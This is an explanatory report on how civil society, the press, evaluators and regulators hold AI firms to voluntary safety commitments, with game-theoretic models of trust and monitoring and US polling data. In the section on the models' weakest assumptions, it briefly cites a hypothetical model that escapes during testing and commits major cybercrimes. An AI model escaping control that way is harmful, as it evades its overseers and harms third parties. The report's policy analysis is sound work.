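# Public Trust, Civil Society and the Accountability of AI Firms

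## Who watches AI firms, what the firms have promised, and what counts as change

The accountability of AI firms concerns who can make them answer for what they do. Since 2023 the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and tell the public what the models can and cannot do. Most of these safety promises are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law requires firms to make them. Some places have binding laws, most notably the European Union with its AI Act, but much AI policy still consists of requests from governments that firms agree to follow.

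Where no law applies, outsiders have the job of holding AI firms to their word. Many of them belong to civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business, such as campaign groups, watchdogs, charities, unions and independent research institutes. Journalists, customers and the firms' own employees also do some of this work. When these people expose or criticise a firm, it may become safer or may only change what it says. The two can be hard to tell apart from a distance, because a firm will usually announce either one in a press release.

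### The watchers and their means of pressure

An outsider can damage a firm's reputation, stop buying from it, supply information that someone else acts on, sue, or get the government to intervene, though few outsiders can do all of these.

| Who | What they can do to a firm | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign groups | Damage its reputation, organise boycotts, file complaints and lawsuits, lobby | Little sight of the firm's internal records |
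| Watchdogs and research institutes | Supply information: gradings, audits, analysis of policy | Heavy reliance on what the firm chooses to publish |
| Journalists | Expose conduct and damage reputation | Need for sources; readers' attention moves on |
| Customers | Take their money elsewhere | Seldom know how a model was tested |
| Employees | Supply inside information, object, resign | Confidentiality terms, career risk |
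| Outside evaluators | Test models and check safety claims | Access that often depends on the firm's consent |
| Legislators | Write binding rules, hold hearings | Slow; depend on everyone above for facts |

Only courts and the state can compel a firm to act. Everyone else depends on other people to respond. A news story, for example, has little effect on a firm unless customers leave over it, recruits turn down jobs, or a legislator takes it up. Public scrutiny, meaning attention from the press, civil society, customers or voters that makes a firm's conduct known and judged, therefore works through a series of steps and can fail at any of them.

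Watchdogs sit near the start of that chain. After OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined what it would take to make the blueprint work. It found that the most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and third-party audits, depended on prerequisites that OpenAI had not stated. A critique like this imposes no penalty on OpenAI by itself, but it gives a legislator or a reporter a specific question to put to the company.

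Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a firm's models or review its safety claims, and they have privileged access that most watchdogs lack. Some are private bodies and some belong to governments. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Department of Commerce, examine models before and after public release. Such access does not always help other watchdogs. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) covers a separate federal arrangement under which developers can voluntarily hand a model to the government for up to 30 days before release, and a mix of administration officials runs the review. The government has kept the rules private, so a campaign group can hardly accuse a firm of breaking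 them.

### Four sets of promises

The main commitments, in order, are these:

- In July 2023 seven firms made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on product safety, system security and public trust; eight more firms joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.
- At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 firms signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not bring below limits set in advance.
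- Individual firms have issued those safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a firm tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them; Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs out in 2023, before Seoul.
- On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, with the auditors due by 31 December according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

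*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the 2023 commitments line by line. The firms promised to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work), and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and use AI to address large social problems. Some of these commitments are concrete, but others are worded so loosely that it is hard to say what would break them. For example, firms "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

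The July version was also too narrow. It covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so a firm slightly behind its rivals could have kept releasing models without the promise ever applying. When the second group of firms joined in September, the White House changed the test to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own current best.

No one was put in charge of checking whether the firms kept their commitments. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the July announcement for the Associated Press, noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues also complained that the commitments came with no penalty and no monitoring mechanism. They added that a public pledge can create the "illusion" of significant action at a firm that has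 changed nothing.

The 2023 commitments were meant to be temporary, and the firms said they would follow them until regulation on the same subjects came into force. According to the July text's entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the administration was also developing an executive order and meant to pursue bipartisan legislation (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House likewise presented the pledges as steps to take while the government worked on regulation.

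Three years later, the 2026 accord also defers legislation. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and that Trump called it "morally binding". They added that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

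A promise may even make a binding rule less likely. If people see a firm acting on its own, they may feel less need for a law, an effect this report calls pre-emption of demand. Governments show something similar. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and jurisdictions, some 126 of which had a commitment on responsible AI. Where a framework was active, however, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases. In a foreword, the philanthropist Vilas Dhar warns that once nearly every government has a commitment to show, the pressure to turn it into protection can fade. The index does not grade companies, so it cannot show whether the same thing happens with them, but the worry could easily apply to them too.

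### Trust and trustworthiness

One stated aim of the 2023 commitments was to earn public trust. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a firm or a regulator, while trustworthiness is whether that reliance is deserved. Mitja Kara, in a brief for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich, describes trustworthiness as a normative property that a person, institution or technology has by meeting criteria that justify trust. A firm can raise trust with an advertising campaign without becoming more trustworthy. It can also become more trustworthy by tightening its security in ways the public never hears about, which leaves trust unchanged.

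Research on public attitudes often leaves unclear what people are trusting. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found the word "trust" more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. Depending on the study, the word could mean the reliability of a system or confidence in the institution behind it. A patient, for example, may accept an AI diagnosis because they trust the hospital. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, argue that trust in a system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable. They also cite evidence from content moderation that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI. A survey showing that people trust "AI" therefore doesn't necessarily show that they trust the firms that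 make it.

Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, object to the common aim of maximising trust, because pursuing it regardless of how systems perform invites "manufactured trust". Maggetti's panel text for an ECPR political science conference, *Worthy of Trust?* (2025), explains the term as inflated trust that fails to reflect a system's underlying quality. Busuioc and Maggetti want a measure of "healthy skepticism" but not blanket distrust, which they accept can undermine good government. Flanders and Nungsari summarise the pair's 2026 article as a case for calibrated trust, grounded in vulnerability, accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as calibrated when it is aligned with trustworthiness.

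Busuioc and Maggetti were writing about AI in public services. For private firms, there is a further argument about incentives. If customers trust every AI firm whatever it does, or distrust them all, a careful firm wins no more business than a careless one. A firm has a commercial reason to behave well only if reliance on it rises and falls with its conduct. The form of this that concerns customers most directly is conditional trust, which means using a product only when there is good information that its maker or its regulator behaves well.

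The public lacks much of the information it needs to calibrate its trust in AI firms. Hardly any customer can test a model for dangerous capabilities, and a firm's safety framework describes what the firm intends, which may differ from what it does. People therefore have to rely on the judgement of evaluators, journalists and regulators, whose own trustworthiness then matters too. Calibrated trust is still the better aim, but it requires a great deal from these groups.

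### A ladder of outcomes

"The firm responded" can mean very different things. It helps to sort responses onto four rungs:

1. A changed statement: the firm apologises, makes a pledge or signs an accord.
2. A changed disclosure: it publishes something it used to keep back, such as the results of a safety test.
3. A changed product or internal practice: it delays a model, adds a safeguard, or gives its safety staff the power to stop a release.
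4. A binding constraint: a statute, court order or enforceable contract means that the firm cannot go back on the change without risking a penalty.

Changes higher on the ladder are generally harder to undo, but not necessarily safer. A weak law may achieve less than a strict internal rule, and a disclosure can matter a great deal if an evaluator finds a serious flaw in it.

The third rung matters most for safety in the short run and is also the hardest to see. Wang and colleagues scored firms only on what the firms had published. As they acknowledge, only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, so a firm might be keeping the others without saying so, and it might have good security reasons for saying little about how it protects model weights. A low score on weight protection could therefore mean either weak security or a lack of disclosure. Employees and outside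 evaluators matter so much because telling the two apart requires inside access.

The same ladder applies to the 2026 accord. Signing it was a changed statement. Hiring an auditor the firm did not have before would be a changed practice, and publishing the auditor's findings would be a changed disclosure. The accord would become a binding constraint only if legislators or a court gave somebody the power to enforce it.

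### Five checks for reading a case

A change's place on the ladder does not show who caused it. Five checks are useful for investigating the cause in any individual case.

The first thing to check is when a change began, because a change that began before the criticism cannot be a response to it. Firms often present old plans as new concessions, and several steps in the 2026 accord were already under way. Similarly, Anthropic's 2023 safety framework cannot be a result of the 2024 Seoul commitments, though those commitments may have influenced firms that had no framework yet.

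The firm's stated reason is also evidence, but it is weak, because a company facing criticism has motives to say that it acted on principle and had planned the change all along. An admission that outside pressure changed its mind is stronger evidence, since it is less flattering.

The third check is whether something other than public scrutiny, such as a lawsuit, a regulator or a commercial motive, could explain the change. In AI, government pressure is particularly hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the Trump administration's use of export controls against Anthropic works as an implicit threat to other developers, and that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that refuse. If that is right, a firm may join a safety scheme because it fears the government, not because of public criticism. Wang and colleagues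 would like signatories to report what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed their behaviour. Until firms do that, outsiders can only guess whether it did.

A change also has to last. The 2023 commitments outlived the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which was rescinded, but a pledge can remain in place long after a firm has stopped acting on it. Checks therefore need to cover what the firm is doing some months after press coverage has ended.

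Finally, it matters whether the change affected safety or only presentation. Some responses to pressure are real and costly but do not make any model less dangerous. At the September 2026 meeting, for example, executives agreed, according to Trump, to answer local opposition to data centres by giving more money to schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs. Those would be tangible gains for the towns concerned.

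On 28 September 2026, the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told CNBC the next day that the company needed to make confident safety cases "so that people don’t have a bunch of anxiety", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Holding back a model changes a product, which counts for much more than changing a statement, and Altman mentioned public worry when he explained the decision. But it is unclear whether public scrutiny caused the halt. It came a day before OpenAI's president went to the White House, and a firm might stop a release because of its own test results, without any outside pressure. A halt is also temporary, so its value depends on what the company fixes before the next release.

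## What game theory predicts about trust, reporting and safe development

Formal models can test the chain of steps through which public scrutiny works. They assign each person in the chain a payoff, and researchers work out whether that person would gain by doing their part. The models can show which steps would fail even if everyone acted sensibly, and how strong a public response would have to be before firms do better by developing AI safely. They can't show how OpenAI or Anthropic will behave, because nobody has fitted the models in this section to data from real AI firms.

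The models all use evolutionary game theory, which doesn't assume that people are perfectly rational. Each population consists of players who follow simple strategies, such as "always adopt" or "never adopt". The players interact, receive payoffs, and occasionally compare themselves with another member of their own population. If the other player is earning more, they tend to copy that player's strategy. Strategies with above-average payoffs therefore spread, and the models show whether the mix of strategies settles, and where. If cutting corners earns a developer more than building safely, safe development declines, however much harm results.

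The four game-theoretic models of AI below come from overlapping teams, and The Anh Han of Teesside University co-authored all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between four independent groups would be.

### A regulator with no reason to regulate

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model three populations. A user either trusts an AI system and adopts it, or refuses. A developer either follows the safety rules, at an extra cost $c_P$, or cuts corners. A regulator, which could be a public agency or a private audit firm, either enforces the rules at a cost $c_R$ or doesn't bother. When the user adopts, the payoffs are as follows:

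| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | $b_U$ | $b_P - c_P$ | $b_R - c_R$ |
| Safe | Lax | $b_U$ | $b_P - c_P$ | $b_R$ |
| Unsafe | Enforces | $\varepsilon b_U$ | $b_P - u$ | $b_R - c_R - v$ |
| Unsafe | Lax | $\varepsilon b_U$ | $b_P$ | $b_R$ |

Here $b_U$, $b_P$ and $b_R$ are what the user, developer and regulator gain from adoption. The regulator's gain is funding that arrives only when people use AI. Punishing an unsafe developer lowers the developer's payoff by $u$ and the regulator's by $v$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the user's benefit that remains when the product is unsafe, and a negative value means net harm. If the user refuses to adopt, nobody gains anything, but a safe developer still spends $c_P$ and an enforcing regulator still spends $c_R$.

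Now compare the regulator's two options. Against a safe developer, enforcing leaves it worse off by $c_R$. Against an unsafe one whose product people use, it is worse off by $c_R + v$. Let $x$ be the share of users who trust and $y$ the share of developers who are safe. Averaged over everyone the regulator might meet, its gain from doing its job is

$$-c_R - x(1-y)v$$

Both terms are costs, so the gain is always negative. The funding $b_R$ drops out because the regulator receives it either way. Enforcement therefore dies out. A developer's gain from safety is $uxz - c_P$, where $z$ is the share of regulators that enforce, so once $z$ is zero, developers have no reason to be safe and a bigger fine changes nothing. Users then adopt unsafe products if these are still of some use to them ($\varepsilon > 0$) and otherwise adopt nothing.

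One remedy is to pay regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. This helps, but the reward disappears when there is nobody left to catch. Some of the simulations therefore fell into a cycle in which developers behaved safely, regulators stopped enforcing the rules because it no longer paid, unsafe products came back, and enforcement resumed.

The other remedy is conditional trust. Suppose users can see each regulator's reputation and adopt only when it is good. A lax regulator then loses its funding, and the gain from enforcing becomes

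$$-c_R + b_R x + (b_{fo} - v)x(1-y)$$

where $b_{fo}$ is the reward for catching an unsafe developer. The new term, $b_R x$, doesn't vanish when all developers are safe, so regulators keep a reason to stay alert. The authors set $b_R = 4$ and compare a cheap regime, $c_R = 0.5$, with an expensive one, $c_R = 5$. Putting those values into the formula with every developer safe, enforcement pays in the cheap regime once more than an eighth of users are discerning. In the expensive regime it doesn't pay even if all of them are. The simulations fit this. With cheap regulation, conditional trust led to safe development, enforcement and wide adoption. With expensive regulation it failed, and where unsafe AI was still mildly useful, it reduced adoption.

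A private auditor whose fee doesn't depend on how thoroughly it checks is in the same position as the regulator in the table, and the auditors that six firms agreed to hire under the 2026 White House accord could easily end up in that position too. The remedy requires people to know which auditors are good. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that evaluators could register their planned tests in advance, and that a register of models could let users match an evaluation to the system it covers. Users have very little basis for judging a review whose rules are secret, like the federal pre-release scheme.

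### Media as the only check

Much of the world has no AI regulator yet. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers a setting without a regulator, where the press takes on that role. It motivates this choice with cases such as Google's correction of an AI search feature after public ridicule.

Users in this model have four strategies: refuse every product, adopt every product, follow a lazy outlet that guesses at random, or follow a reliable outlet. The reliable outlet identifies a developer correctly with probability $q$, and following it costs the user $c_i$, the cost of investigation that the outlet passes on to readers in some form.

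| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Developer's income if safe | Developer's income if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse always | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Adopt always | $b_u$ | $-c_u$ | $b_c$ | $b_c$ |
| Follow lazy outlet | $0.5b_u$ | $-0.5c_u$ | $0.5b_c$ | $0.5b_c$ |
| Follow reliable outlet | $qb_u - c_i$ | $-(1-q)c_u - c_i$ | $qb_c$ | $(1-q)b_c$ |

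A safe developer also pays $c_c$, the cost of safety, whatever the user does.

Only the last row gives a developer any reason to be safe. In the first three, income is the same either way. Among users who follow the reliable outlet, a safe developer earns $qb_c$ and an unsafe one $(1-q)b_c$, a difference of $(2q-1)b_c$. If $s$ is the share of users in that row, safe development pays only when

$$(2q-1)\,b_c\,s > c_c$$

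This example uses the model, but its numbers are not from the paper. Suppose each sale is worth $b_c = 4$ to the developer and safety costs $c_c = 1$. If an outlet is right 90% of the time, the left side of the condition is $3.2s$, so $s$, the share of users who follow the outlet, must exceed about 31%. If the outlet is right 60% of the time, the left side is $0.8s$, which can't reach 1 even if every user follows the outlet. The break-even accuracy when every user follows the outlet is 62.5%.

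These thresholds depend only on the ratio of $b_c$ to $c_c$. The main simulations use 0.4 and 0.1, which is the same ratio, so the 31% threshold applies to them too. A few per cent of customers leaving over a bad story would fall far short of that, unless safety were very cheap compared with the revenue at stake.

The simulations were similarly sensitive to cost and accuracy. A sale was worth 0.4, and with an outlet that was right 90% of the time, cooperation broke down once the cost of safety passed roughly 0.25 or the cost of reliable reporting passed about 0.35. Within those limits, the press could sustain safe development and adoption without a regulator, but it didn't always do so.

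### How success can erode scrutiny

Whether users will keep paying for reliable reporting depends on how many developers are safe. Write $y$ for that share again. Compared with adopting everything, following the reliable outlet spares the user $qc_u(1-y)$ in harm from unsafe products. It costs the fee $c_i$, plus $(1-q)b_u y$ in benefits lost to false alarms about safe products. Reliable reporting is therefore worth having only while

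$$qc_u(1-y) > (1-q)b_u y + c_i$$

These numbers are again worked out from the model and do not appear in the paper. If a safe product is worth $b_u = 1$, an unsafe one does harm of $c_u = 2$, the fee is $c_i = 0.1$ and accuracy is $q = 0.9$, the condition for subscribing becomes $1.8(1-y) > 0.1y + 0.1$, or $y < 0.895$. Once about 89% of developers are safe, a user does better by cancelling the subscription and adopting every product.

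When fewer than about 27% of developers are safe, refusing every product is better than following even the reliable outlet, because the outlet's fee and occasional mistakes outweigh the benefit of the few good products it finds.

Together, the two calculations imply that reporting and safety can move in a cycle. Reliable reporting attracts followers, and once they exceed 31% of users, more developers build safely. When more than 89% of developers are safe, users stop following the reporting and adopt products blindly. Followers then fall below 31%, developers gain by cutting corners, and unsafe products return. This makes reporting valuable again, and followers may recover in time. But if the share of safe developers drops below 27% first, users start refusing all products, and even safe developers are left without customers.

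With one set of parameter values, a simulated population in which half the developers were safe at the start cycled indefinitely, while one that started with 45% safe developers collapsed into unsafe products that nobody used. Of the 1,172,286 starting mixes simulated, 38.6% collapsed. When random experimentation was added to a finite population, the simulated players could escape from the collapsed state.

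Trust can erode monitoring. Each user who pays for scrutiny helps to discipline developers, and other users benefit from the safer products without paying for scrutiny themselves. The better the discipline works, the less any single user gains from paying for it. In this model, blind trust and safe development therefore can't last together unless safety costs the developer nothing.

Making the reporting free only partly solves this. With $c_i = 0$ in the example above, users still abandon the reliable outlet once safety reaches about 95%, because of its false alarms. In practice, the erosion could be slower than in the model. Philanthropy funds many watchdogs, so they don't depend on subscribers, and people read the news for reasons other than choosing a chatbot. But even a free report takes attention to read, and readers can ignore it as easily as a paid one.

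### Commentators with interests of their own

So far the reliable outlet has been reliable by assumption. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, give commentators a choice. They can pay $c_I$ to investigate, which guarantees a correct verdict, or they can guess and be wrong with probability $p_w$. A correct verdict earns them a reputational benefit $b_I$ and a wrong one costs them $c_w$, but only if users are following. If a share $f$ of users follow commentary, the gain from investigating is

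$$f\,p_w(b_I + c_w) - c_I$$

The paper mostly sets $p_w = 0.5$ and $c_w = 1$. With a low investigation cost ($c_I = 0.5$) and a benefit of 1, investigating is worthwhile once half of users follow the reports. With a high cost ($c_I = 5$), the benefit would have to exceed 9 even if every user followed them. Guessing is tempting because a commentator who doesn't investigate is still right half the time. The formula also adds a second route to erosion, in which users stop following reports and commentators then lose their reason to investigate.

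The paper compares two roles for commentators. In one, they investigate developers, and users avoid the developers that the commentators expose. In the other, they investigate regulators, and users avoid products whose regulator is lax.

Investigating developers requires fewer conditions to produce safe development than investigating regulators does. Users follow the commentary, developers build safely and regulators do nothing. In the model, this state is stable if investigating pays and a sale is worth more than the cost of safety. Investigating regulators also produces safe development, but it relies on the regulator to discipline developers, so the regulator's funding must exceed the cost of enforcement and the fine must exceed the cost of safety. This version failed when regulation was very expensive and unsafe AI was still slightly useful.

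That comparison is limited because users in this model can only follow the commentary or refuse AI entirely. They can't adopt AI blindly, which is the option that undermined the reliable press in the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues. Press scrutiny is stable here largely because the model omits that option. And since regulators stop enforcing when commentators investigate developers directly, no other check on developers remains if the commentators lose interest.

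The researchers also had four copies of the same language model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, play a single round of the game as commentator, user, developer and regulator, without communicating. The commentators usually investigated when the reputational benefit was high enough. Developers were safer when commentators investigated them directly than when commentators investigated regulators. Regulators mostly failed to regulate, even in the version where commentators watched them, which the theory had not predicted.

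This provides a modest check on the mathematics but almost no evidence about how people make decisions, such as how an editor decides whether to spend three months on an investigation. The prompt listed the payoffs for every combination of choices and told each model to maximise its reward, so a model that read the table and picked the profitable option should roughly match the theory.

### Repeated dealings

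Most people use the same AI product repeatedly and can change their minds about it. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model this as a repeated game between users and developers. They define trust as reduced monitoring, a definition taken from *Disentangling trust from cooperation* by Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in which trusting someone means you stop checking what they do. This is narrower than a general willingness to rely on a firm, since a person can use a product every day and still check it.

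Some users in the model always adopt the product and some never do. A third group checks every round and leaves if the product was unsafe. A fourth checks every round until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, then checks only one round in four, and goes back to checking every round if it finds a problem. The last group checks less often once a developer has repeatedly been unsafe. The model represents regulators only as a fixed penalty on unsafe developers.

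Three outcomes are stable in the long run:

- Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts, which can happen whenever unsafe AI does net harm.
- Developers are unsafe and everybody adopts, which happens when unsafe AI is still useful and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Developers are safe and everybody adopts, which requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety.

The last condition is strict because users in that state have stopped checking, so only the penalty restrains the developer. If the penalty is too small, developers stay safe only if users check. In one set of simulations, the penalty was 0.1, safety cost 0.5 and a sale was worth 4, so the penalty alone was far too weak to make developers safe. When checking cost little, they became safe anyway. At a checking cost of 0.5, the population cycled, as users checked less after a run of good behaviour and developers then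 exploited them. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and adoption collapsed.

Each vigilant user has much more influence over developers when the game is repeated. With the same values over ten rounds, an unsafe developer earns an average of 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, compared with 3.5 for a safe developer. The unsafe developer averages 0.39 a round from a user who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. If all the remaining users adopt blindly, safe development becomes more profitable once about 11% of users check. This threshold is calculated from the model's payoffs rather than taken from the paper. It is well below the 31% in the one-shot example, partly because the cost of safety is lower here but mainly because an unsafe developer loses all later sales to a vigilant user.

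So a minority of users who check can be enough, provided it doesn't disappear. In a further set of simulations, players learned from their own trial and error instead of copying others. A mix of user strategies survived for longer, and developers kept building safe products at higher checking costs. When players experimented more, 56% of developers still built safe products at a checking cost of 2, half the value of a safe product to the user. Faster learning had the opposite effect, because users quickly moved to adopting products without checking.

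The best argument in the models for professional watchdogs may be that ordinary users will be tempted to stop checking a firm when they see others doing fine without checking. A research institute or a reporter whose job is to check has other reasons to continue. But their findings discipline a firm only if enough customers would leave on hearing them.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

All of these results assume that users get some usable signal of safety. Alalawi and colleagues assume that regulators' reputations are public, and Bashir and colleagues assume that a check reveals the truth. How realistic this is depends on the danger. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics of product safety and finds that the less consumers can see of a product's risks, the further care tends to fall below the efficient level. Trout, who works for a company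 that insures AI risks, thinks that the day-to-day reliability of consumer chatbots is fairly visible because of public benchmarks and reviewers. Data practices and slow harms, such as a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions, are harder to see. Business customers may struggle to foresee the effects of deploying a system widely.

The problem is worse for dangerous capabilities. A reporter can test whether a chatbot invents legal cases, but can't easily test how well a company protects its model weights. In the worked example above, if the press judges such questions correctly less than 62.5% of the time, no amount of public attention makes safe development the better strategy for a company.

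The models also assume that the developer loses a sale when someone refuses to use its product. This is roughly right for someone who cancels a chatbot subscription, but many people encounter AI through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer relations. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers first. The provider is affected only indirectly, through the access fees it can negotiate.

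Competition generally pushes the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't capture the full value of a safer model. Minimum safety standards raise investment in the model, though strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers everyday failures, not catastrophic risks, but it suggests that public anger may be directed at the company whose name is on the website and put less pressure on the provider.

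The most damaging assumption for AI safety is that unsafe products harm the people who use them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out wider harms, such as biased decisions against minorities. Suppose an unsafe product is just as useful to its user as a safe one, and all the harm falls on other people. A self-interested user then gains nothing from knowing which products are safe, and following the reliable outlet only adds a fee and some false alarms. The share of users following it falls to zero, and the developer no longer has a reason to be safe.

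Trout makes the same distinction for markets in general, arguing that they discipline firms much better for accidents that hurt customers than for accidents that hurt third parties. One of the paper's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The model is not yet on sale, so customers cannot refuse to buy it. Users who care about strangers could still boycott the firm afterwards, but the game-theoretic models do not include such users, and a boycott on behalf of others would need the same large shares of users to work.

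Finally, reputations have to distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones. The reliable outlet above makes random mistakes, but real commentators can also be biased in one direction, a limitation that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues raise. Extending their payoff table shows that a developer's reward for safety depends on the gap between how often the press clears safe developers and how often it clears unsafe ones. That gap is zero for an outlet that praises every AI product and for one that condemns them all.

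The same problem arises when customers judge a whole industry together. Trout notes that they can often see an industry's reputation more easily than the quality of one product, so a careless firm can benefit from its rivals' good reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. It worked unusually well, but it had the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke licences.

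Verifying a reputation also takes effort. Perret and colleagues give the example of online reviews, which buyers already struggle to authenticate and language models make cheaper to fake. The models also assume that firms are judged continually, when in practice a firm may go unnoticed for months and then face a scandal. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future research.

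## What opinion surveys show about trust in AI firms and regulators

In the models above, firms behave better only if enough people would stop using a product after learning that its maker or regulator behaves badly. Opinion polls don't directly measure how many people would do this, but they show how much confidence people have in AI firms and governments, and what they want governments to do. The most detailed recent polling is American.

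### Little confidence in companies or the government

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults (The Next Web, 2026) about AI between 17 and 23 February 2026. Pew asked how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. It asked the same two questions in August 2024.

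| Confidence | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 5% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Some | 22% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 41% | 39% | 38% |
| None | 21% | 26% | 20% | 21% |
| Not sure | 9% | 7% | 8% | 6% |

In 2026, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government, and 59% had little or none in companies. Over eighteen months, confidence in companies barely changed, while confidence in the government fell somewhat, mostly because more people had none at all.

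Americans trusted the leaders of AI companies even less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in them, and 45% had none. Trust may have fallen over the summer, but the questions also differ. Pew asked about any company that uses AI, such as a bank, while Quinnipiac asked about the executives of AI firms. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

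Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the share who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The US came last at 31%, just below Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). Singapore came first at 81%, and the average was 54%. These figures measure trust, so they don't show that Singapore regulates AI better than Japan does.

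### Wanting regulation from a government people distrust

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 citizens, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a poll from early October. Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) has the newest results, from a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people.

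| Survey | Fieldwork in 2026 | View | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February to 20 March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Navigator Research | Early October | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Millman (USC) | October | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 72% | 68% |

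Only 8% told Annenberg that the government had done too much, and only 12% told Navigator that they wanted less regulation. The share who told Navigator that they wanted more regulation was 66%, six points higher than in December 2025.

In a USC survey, 78% of respondents thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, and 59% did not trust the national government to act in society's best interest on the issue. Those shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have held both views. The same calculation for AI itself gives at least 32%, although it combines Pew and Annenberg figures from two different samples interviewed at about the same time.

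Holding both views is reasonable, because someone who thinks the government has done too little about AI has a reason to doubt that it will regulate effectively. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated with the president because she thought the government was letting companies do whatever they wanted.

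People may also distrust the government and still prefer it to the companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. It found that 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies over safety, while 16% thought the companies should and 35% weren't sure. The survey also found that 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, compared with 9% who thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

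### Who would do the regulating

Americans are more comfortable with regulators from outside both the government and the industry. Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI:

- independent experts outside the government and the AI industry: 48%
- a new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration: 33%
- AI companies: 21%
- an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations: 21%
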